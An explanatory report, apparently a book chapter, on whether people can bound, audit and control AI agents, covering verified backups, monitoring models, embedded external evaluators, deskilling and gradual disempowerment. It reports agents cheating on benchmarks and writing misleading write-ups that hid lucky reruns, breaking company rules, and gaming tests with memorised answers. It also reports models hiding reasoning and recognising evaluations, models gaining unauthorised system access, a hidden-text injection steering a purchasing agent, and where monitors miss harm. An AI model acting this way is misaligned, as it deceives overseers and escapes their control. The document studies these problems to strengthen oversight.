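The formula assumes that future actions resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the agent gets a new kind of work or the developer updates the model. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of board games and in 100 percent of tasks that involved preparing documents for clients. Watching it play board games would have taught a company almost nothing about how it would treat clients. Good conduct on small purchases may be equally poor evidence of conduct on large ones, where an agent has more to gain.

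### A backup that engineers can verify

Engineers can give an AI system a lot of freedom if a simpler program can always take over in time. Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse robot that can speed up or brake by 1 metre per second every second. At speed v, the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop. Ten times a second, a checking program calculates whether the robot could still stop before the wall if the AI accelerated until the next check. At 2 metres per second and 2.5 metres from the wall, the sums are:

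| If the AI accelerates for | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.1 m/s | 2.295 m | 2.205 m | Allow |
| 0.2 seconds | 2.2 m/s | 2.080 m | 2.420 m | Refuse |

The checking program lets the robot accelerate for another tenth of a second, then switches control to a backup that brakes. The robot stops 9 centimetres from the wall.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. They have to verify only the checking program and the backup, so the design can be used even when the AI is too complicated for anyone to understand. A related method, shielding, blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions and leaves the AI in control. A shield on the robot would prevent it from accelerating but might let it turn.

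Both methods protect against any mistake by the AI that would lead to a state the engineers have defined as unsafe, but they make the robot more cautious. If a wet floor might halve the robot's braking power, the robot has to allow twice the stopping distance and slow down much earlier, even when the floor is dry.

The methods also need a measurable state, a reliable model of how it changes, and a backup that is safe to use. A business has a few quantities that can be measured and predicted in this way. For example, a program could refuse any payment that would leave too little cash for next month's wages. But no sensor measures a supplier's trust, and no equation predicts how customers will react to an advertisement. A backup that does nothing may also cause harm if people are waiting for their orders.

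### When stopping and restoring fail

Gardhouse and colleagues, legal and policy scholars, argue that the EU's AI Act assumes people can set meaningful bounds on a system when they put it into use. They doubt that this holds for agents, and they also doubt two common safeguards. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone can specify those events beforehand, which will often be impossible when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They add that effective oversight can be expensive and can remove the independence that makes agents useful.

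Their point about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can stop an agent for a reason nobody foresaw, but has to notice the problem first. An automatic trigger also doesn't have to be defined in terms of a specific harm. Stopping any agent that contacts more than 20 new people in a day would catch spam, fake invoices and perhaps some frauds nobody has invented yet, though it would miss a single ruinous message to one person.

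The point about rollbacks is harder to answer, because restoring a database does not erase what customers, suppliers and competitors have learned in the meantime. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts, but people had already read the spam.

### Which tasks people can bound

Whether people can bound a task depends on how its possible harms reach the outside world:

| Task | What people can limit beforehand | What remains open |
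|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices or booking travel | Recipients, amounts and total commitments | Whether the purchase was sensible |
| Driving a robot or filling a tank | The physical state, with a verified backup | Faults in the sensors or the model |
| Writing code in a sandbox | Effects outside the sandbox, until someone releases the code | Whether the code does more than pass its tests |
| Researching a question without contacting anyone | The sources and tools the agent can use | Whether the answer is right |
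| Running a business or negotiating | Money, time and the number of people contacted | How the agent treats those people |

People can often divide an open-ended task so that its unpredictable part affects nobody outside the company. For example, a manager might want an agent to "increase our sales in Brazil". The agent could study the market and draft offers in a sandbox from which it cannot send anything. The manager would then choose some of the offers, and a separate program would send them to at most 20 companies a day at fixed prices. The agent can research in any direction because its work stays in the sandbox, and the sending is narrow enough to limit in advance. The company would lose any sale that an agent could have won only by improvising with a customer.

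## Can people audit what an AI agent did?

Once the Brazilian sales campaign is over, the manager has to find out what the agent researched, whom it contacted and whether its offers made sense. That takes a complete record, a standard to judge it by, a reader who can apply the standard, and time. An auditor checking a payroll usually has all four, but they are harder to get when an agent's task was open-ended.

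### What the record contains

An agent's work can leave several kinds of record:

| Record | What produces it | What an auditor can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | The agent, at the end | What the agent presents as its result | It may omit whatever went badly |
| Stated reasoning | The agent, as it works | Why it may have chosen a step | The model can do some of its thinking without writing it down |
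| Action log | A separate program | Each command, message and payment, and its result | It gives no reasons |
| Internal activity | The developer's software, from the model's calculations | Signs of thinking that the agent did not write down | It is hard to interpret, and outsiders rarely have it |

The write-up is the quickest to read and the least reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better way of training AI models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

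Both agents reported better results than this, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

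According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, but they described each method in detail without saying that it was ineffective, borrowed from earlier work, or both. Epoch's staff found this by reading the transcripts and checking the results themselves. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised. It never mentioned the method, but it had searched the starting code for the method's initials.

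This was one task with a handful of agents, which is too little evidence to estimate how often write-ups mislead. But it shows that an auditor needs the transcript and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad comparison in it.

### Does the stated reasoning explain the action?

Epoch's auditors were lucky that the agents wrote down what they were doing. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* also usually wrote out a rule before breaking it. Auditors may not be able to count on this for long. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, auditors lose that explanation of its actions, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

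An agent's stated reasoning can also be complete and sensible but wrong about what caused its decision. Suppose a purchasing agent picks a supplier and writes that it offers the best value, but the supplier's website contains hidden text telling AI agents to choose it. The auditor can test the explanation by running the agent again on the same task, 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without it. If the agent picks that supplier 18 times with the text and 6 times without it, the text caused many of the choices, even if the agent never mentions it. This test takes far more work than reading the log, and someone has to suspect the text first.

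Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing another approach, using tools that inspect the model's internal activity and translate it into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

### How much can people read?

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which takes 500 steps a day, for a total of 100,000 steps. It employs five reviewers who can each read for six hours a day. What they can cover depends on how long a step takes to understand:

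| Time per step | Steps the five reviewers can read | Share of the day's steps | Reviewers needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10,800 | 11% | 46 |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 1.8% | 278 |
| 5 minutes | 360 | 0.4% | 1,389 |

A reviewer might need only ten seconds to confirm that an agent opened the right file. But if each step took a minute to review, the company would need more reviewers than agents.

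Reviewers often need to read whole tasks instead of single steps. If a typical task has 50 steps and each step takes a minute to read, they can read 36 complete tasks out of 2,000. If they pick those tasks at random, there is less than a 4 percent chance that any of them contains a fault that affects 1 task in 1,000.

Reviewers will do better if they choose which actions to read based on the consequences. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of its customers' agent actions as apparently irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have 800 such actions, and its reviewers could spend over two minutes on each.

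The work of reviewing agents will grow with their number. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. If they all worked at the pace of the agents in the example, reading every step would take about 2.8 billion full-time reviewers.

### Who can judge the work?

Auditors can check whether a payment matches an invoice, but whether an agent should have offered a Brazilian retailer a 15 percent discount is a matter of opinion. Two experienced sales managers might disagree about the discount even with the whole record in front of them.

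Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured the same difficulty in research on AI safety. In *TASTE*, they asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was an estimated 53 percent before the discussions and rose to 68 percent afterwards for judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about.

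The final test keeps only 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Human agreement on these pairs was an estimated 77 percent. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even that result might be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

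The human figure is also rough. A more common way of measuring agreement gives 83 percent, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model was given few resources too. The experts and the model might both do better with more effort.

Predicting whether research will succeed is harder than checking whether an agent emailed the wrong person, so these figures probably understate how well people and models can audit routine work. But they may overstate it for open-ended work, because the test left out the close cases. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the clear cases, an agent's owner can reasonably dispute an auditor's finding that the agent showed poor judgement.

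Code is easier to judge in one respect, because a reviewer can run it. But passing tests proves little if the program only looks up memorised answers, as the "compiler" in *SpecBench* did. Knowledgeable reviewers may also fail to pay attention, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed. Auditors can work more slowly than those testers could, but they also have to read long stretches of records in which nothing is wrong.

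### Letting a model read first

A company can have an AI model read every record, compare each action with the user's instructions and the company's rules, and flag the ones that don't seem to fit. A person then reads the flagged cases in context, decides which are real problems, and changes a limit or repairs the agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring after the action separately from measures that block an action.

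The error rates of Anthropic's auto mode, which blocks actions before they run, give a rough idea of what to expect. It missed 17 percent of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 steps in the example are harmful and the reviewing model makes errors at the same rates:

10 × 83% = about 8 harmful steps flagged

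99,990 × 0.4% = about 400 harmless steps flagged

The five reviewers could spend more than four minutes on each of the 408 flagged steps, which is much better than reading 1.8 percent of everything. But only 2 percent of the flagged steps would be harmful, so the reviewers might come to expect false alarms. An after-the-fact reviewer might make fewer errors than auto mode because it can also see what happened next.

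Adding a second reviewing model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss 17 percent of harmful steps independently, they both miss only 17% × 17%, or about 3 percent. But suppose 12 percent of harmful steps involve an excuse that this type of model always accepts, and the model misses 5.7 percent of the others by chance. The sums are then:

One model: 12% + (88% × 5.7%) = 17%

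Two copies: 12% + (88% × 5.7% × 5.7%) = 12.3%

Ten copies would still miss 12 percent, for the same reason that Buncefield's three alarms failed together. Auto mode tends to assume that the user agreed to a dangerous action. Copies may share this error, because another copy reading the same messages might well assume the same.

A model from another developer may miss different problems, although developers train their models on much of the same text. Simple programs can check some things without judgement, such as whether a payment went to an approved account. As with trading alerts, people should also read a random sample of what the model did not flag. Outside tests can also find weaknesses. In October 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

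### Auditors from outside

A company that audits its own agents decides what to look for and what to publish. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside the two companies.

At Anthropic, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

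METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Redactions were a bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial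 uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

When a committee of British MPs asked about the missing evidence, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it because it could help other AI developers advance faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to rely on METR's interpretation, although METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

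Money can also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. The main terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and in a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

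| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, with six people for four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | The first phase covers only that run |
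| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, for six weeks | OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

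Some of the terms do protect the assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the terms ban publishing results about internal-only models, the systems outsiders know least about.

A favourable report from any of these assessors would need careful reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and points to evidence that models can recognise when someone is evaluating them. The assessors also have no power to tighten a limit, so an unfavourable report may change nothing. The regulators who found gaps in JPMorgan's surveillance could fine the bank, but METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade.

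### When review comes too late

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in setting up an outside firm's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic has since changed some of its practices, begun a detailed analysis and planned an independent review by METR. These steps came too late to prevent the three intrusions, though they may prevent another.

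More frequent review reduces how often a harmful action is repeated, but it can't prevent the first one. Suppose a fault causes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a company's agents complete 2,000 tasks a day. If every review finds the fault and staff correct it at once, a weekly review allows up to about 14 harmful actions and a daily review about two. If each one is a mistaken refund of $100, reducing the number may be enough. If each one publishes a patient's medical records, even a daily review comes too late for about two patients, because nobody can make strangers forget what they have read or delete every copy.

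The company could instead hold each of the 800 actions a day that appear irreversible until one of the five reviewers has read it. Reviewers could then stop a harmful action, but the agents would have to wait for permission again, and an action that the software had wrongly classed as reversible would still run immediately.

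## Do people who only set limits and review results stay in control?

A manager who has the right to change every limit and switch off every agent may still decide very little. In the earlier example of a company with 200 agents, five reviewers had authority over all 100,000 steps a day but could read only 1,800 if they spent a minute on each step.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. In their model, an overseer and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. An overseer who finds out makes the choice. One who doesn't will accept the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. If the overseer finds out with probability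 E and the subordinate with probability e, the chance that the subordinate in effect decides is:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose an AI agent finds the best option in 90 percent of cases, and an overseer who studies the cases closely finds it in 60 percent. The agent then decides the 36 percent of cases in which it finds the best option and the overseer doesn't. If the overseer takes on many more agents and finds the best option in only 10 percent of cases, the agents decide 81 percent, even though the overseer's formal powers haven't changed.

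Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority. They also argue that subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, which is a reason to accept some loss of control. That reason is weaker for software, because developers can make it search just as thoroughly no matter how often people overrule it.

A hard limit partly avoids this problem. A $5,000 cap blocks a $6,000 order even if only the agent knows why the order makes sense. But somebody has to set the cap, and they need information to do it. Credit Suisse's risk managers could set limits on Archegos, but the bank relied partly on Archegos's own account of what other banks charged. If a company sets next year's cap from an agent's summary of this year's spending, the agent has some real authority over its own limit.

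Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that effective oversight of agents requires knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. It treats real-time monitoring as necessary alongside limits set beforehand and audits afterwards. It is hard to generalize from one laboratory, and a shop's purchasing agent may need less watching than a scientific experiment. Still, people who only set limits and read records cannot intervene in time unless an automatic stop acts for them.

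### Does oversight wear away skill?

Overseers can lose control without giving up any powers if they forget how to do the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about laws such as the EU's AI Act, which assume that the overseer is competent even though AI is now taking over the work that gives overseers practice.

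The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

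Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate rather than lowered it. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the growths doctors missed may have been mainly the less dangerous ones.

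A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
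|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5 percent was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a modest loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because someone who takes over from a failed AI system was probably relying on it until shortly before, like the Polish doctors.

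*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The effects on people who oversee AI agents are even harder to judge. The Polish doctors kept doing some examinations unaided, but a manager who audits purchasing agents may not have negotiated with a supplier for years, and new employees might never learn how.

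A hospital could also accept some loss of skill and still help its patients on average. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gains those 8 points in the 90 percent of examinations that use AI and loses 6 points in the rest:

(0.9 × 8) − (0.1 × 6) = 6.6 points

These figures come from different hospitals, so the sum is only an illustration. But it shows how a sensible decision about average results can leave an organisation with worse human backup.

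Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors in January and 9 of 20 in June, their manager would have a warning that does not depend on the reviewers' confidence. The same test could become workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, especially if managers use the scores to decide who gets a raise.

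The loss of attention may also affect how the AI is trained. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries over ones that help people find mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism, not a measured effect.

### Limits that loosen a little at a time

Skilled overseers can still give control away by relaxing the limits. Suppose a company caps an agent's daily spending at $10,000 and raises the cap by 20 percent after every quarter without a serious fault. After three quiet years, the cap is:

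$10,000 × 1.2¹² = about $89,000

Each increase looks modest and has a clean record behind it. Now suppose that the agent has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in any quarter, and that this never changes. The chance of 12 quiet quarters in a row is:

0.95¹² = 54%

The company is therefore more likely than not to reach a cap almost nine times as high, even if the agent becomes no safer. If the risk were 10 percent a quarter, there would still be a 28 percent chance of 12 quiet quarters, so the clean record is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The evidence is weaker still if faults stayed small because of the original cap.

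Real limits have loosened in less regular ways. Citigroup raised a 5 percent price control to 15 percent when the pandemic made markets volatile, then left it there for two years. Credit Suisse raised its limits on Archegos after the client had exceeded them for months. These cases became public because of large losses, so they don't show how often firms loosen a limit harmlessly or tighten one in time. Some loosening is also right, since a cap that blocks genuine purchases every day was probably set too low.

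Two habits would make the drift easier to notice. Managers could compare every proposed limit with the original as well as the current one, so that the last increase in the example appears as a ninefold rise instead of a 20 percent one. They could also give each relaxation an end date, as industrial plants do when they bypass a safety interlock. Citigroup's 15 percent setting would then have lapsed unless someone argued for keeping it.

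### When stopping costs too much

A kill switch gives people less control once they can no longer afford to use it. Suppose an insurer has an agent that settles claims. In the first year, its experienced clerks can take over if the agent stops. By the fourth year, most of them have left. On some mornings a warning sign appears, and ignoring a real fault would cost $2 million. The insurer does better to stop the agent for a day only if the chance of a fault is high enough:

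| | Cost of stopping for a day | Chance of a fault that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20,000 | More than 1% |
| Year 4 | $500,000 | More than 25% |

If the warning means a 10 percent chance of a fault, the manager should stop the agent in the first year and let it run in the fourth. The button works equally well in both years, and the manager acts sensibly each time.

Dependence can begin before the AI takes over the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in human skills once they expect automation. They also observe that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the more tempting it becomes to get around it. The insurer would be most tempted in the fourth year, when it has the fewest people who could notice a fault.

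Regular practice would limit the problem. If the insurer switched the agent off for one day every month, it would have to keep enough clerks to do the work without it, and they would stay in practice. The insurer would also find out, before any emergency, what it loses by stopping the agent. But work would be slower on those days, and the company would have to pay people it otherwise doesn't need, so a manager under pressure to save money might cancel the exercise.

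### Two views of where this leads

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people can stay in control of advanced AI without approving everything it does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe approving every action and relying completely on a model's good behaviour as opposite extremes. Many methods lie between them, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, restricted access and reversible actions. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole system.

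Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Factory work has already shifted from manual labour to programming machines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. They think market forces will drive most of the change, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and failed. They accept that regulation is needed where companies can pass the cost of accidents on to others.

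Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI replaces those contributions, people may keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of their leverage over those institutions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

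Limits on each system would not prevent many systems from together causing an outcome that no one chose. Suppose 1,000 companies let agents choose suppliers, and the agents favour those whose catalogues software can read easily. Small firms that sell through conversation lose their customers and close, even though every agent stays under its spending cap and every purchase passes its audit.

Medical trials offer some support to each side. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44 percent. People did less of the work and the results improved, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors who could use GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent.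 If involving a person lowers the measured result, an employer has a reason to remove that person, which is the kind of incentive that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to the disempowerment argument is that institutions can add limits at the level where the harm appears. For instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, when limits at each firm had proved insufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread, both in high-stakes work and elsewhere, which would leave time to respond. They take systemic harms such as inequality and concentrated power very seriously, but think these are unlikely to threaten human existence.

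Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. People form movements, refuse to use a technology and demand laws because of what they expect it to do, not only after it has changed their lives, so a smooth loss of control with little opposition is unlikely. This is a good objection to treating that loss as inevitable, but it does not establish that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička expects serious conflict along the way.

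Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the drift they describe can happen without the errors that markets punish. A company has no commercial reason to drop an agent that meets its targets, even if people's influence shrinks. They also doubt that one institution can reliably rescue another. For example, if a state supports people whose jobs have disappeared, those people become more dependent on the state while it depends less on them.

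This answer is right that limits set by individual firms leave a gap, since nobody at the insurer or the purchasing company is responsible for the combined effect. Its further claim, that the loss could become permanent and endanger humanity, depends on a long chain of predictions about AI replacing people in almost every role. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on predictions, including that adoption will be slow even where mistakes do little harm. That may not hold everywhere. In coding, for example, many Claude Code users had already stopped approving every action by June 2026.

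### What would separate the two views

Both views predict that AI will do more of the work, so a rising share of AI decisions does not favour either. A growing number of oversight jobs would not settle it either, because the people in them might approve everything. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised. Such figures would be more useful alongside measures of whether people can still change the result:

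| What to measure | If people keep control | If control drains away |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Stays high as agents take on more | Falls while approvals stay high |
| Changes to limits | People propose many and reject some of the AI's proposals | AI proposes most and people rarely alter them |
| Days a firm can work with its AI switched off | Stays the same or rises | Falls towards zero |
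| Public objections to a harmful use of AI | Often lead firms or governments to change it | Rarely change anything, even when most people object |

A single organisation could collect the data for the first three rows within a few years. Data for the last row is harder to collect, because people disagree about which uses are harmful, and a government may ignore its citizens for reasons unrelated to AI. Good results in the first three rows would not answer all of the disempowerment argument, because every company could control its own agents while the public lost influence over the companies.

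### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a test of control that does not require a person to be present. The test has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and accepted responsibility for it.

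A high-level switch on a petrol tank does well on tracking because it responds to the main reason to stop filling, which is that the tank is nearly full. Tracking is harder for an automated purchasing agent. Suppose a newspaper reports that an approved supplier uses forced labour. If the company's limits cover only prices and approved suppliers, and the next review is three weeks away, the agent may keep ordering until then. A human buyer who read the news could stop the same day.

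An AI agent could also read the news report about forced labour and might decide not to order, so it can respond to more human reasons than a simple switch can. But the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often knew a company rule and broke it to reach the user's goal, so recognising a reason doesn't ensure that an agent will act on it. The company could test tracking by giving an agent the same purchase with and without the report and checking whether its decision changes.

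Tracing is difficult when several companies share the work. At PocketOS, none of them seems to have known everything the access token allowed. Nannini and colleagues argue that the first duty of a company that supplies an agent is to list everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data and systems it connects to, and the people it affects. Such a list would give someone a chance to understand the whole system, but it would have to be kept current, since one new tool or password can make it wrong.

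Reading the records afterwards does not by itself satisfy either condition, because in Manheim and Homewood's terms it is oversight, not control. A company that tells an agent to buy chairs or pay salaries can pass the test more easily than one that tells it to "grow the business", because a manager can understand the possible outcomes of a narrow task before accepting responsibility for it.

### Who takes the blame

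Putting a person's name in the records can also make them appear to have control they lack. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Current practice makes this likely. Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies leave oversight almost entirely to users, telling them to check an agent's work without giving them adequate means to do it. If one of the 100,000 daily steps in the example causes serious harm and the five reviewers choose what to read at random, there is a 98.2 percent chance that none of them will have seen it. Punishing the reviewers would not have prevented the harm, and it might lead the owner to blame carelessness when the real problem was having too few reviewers.

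Holding a top executive responsible does not guarantee that the executive understands the system either. The SEC requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls, but it expected this to take about five hours a year. The certification identifies someone who, unlike a junior reviewer, has the power to pay for better controls. Whether it satisfies the tracing condition depends on what the chief executive learned from the specialists before signing.

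Reviewers still need some responsibility, or they could approve everything without reading it. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each person could see and change. For example, a reviewer who opened the record of a forged invoice and ignored it should be responsible for that, and the manager who assigned five reviewers to 200 agents should be responsible for the 98,200 steps a day that nobody read.
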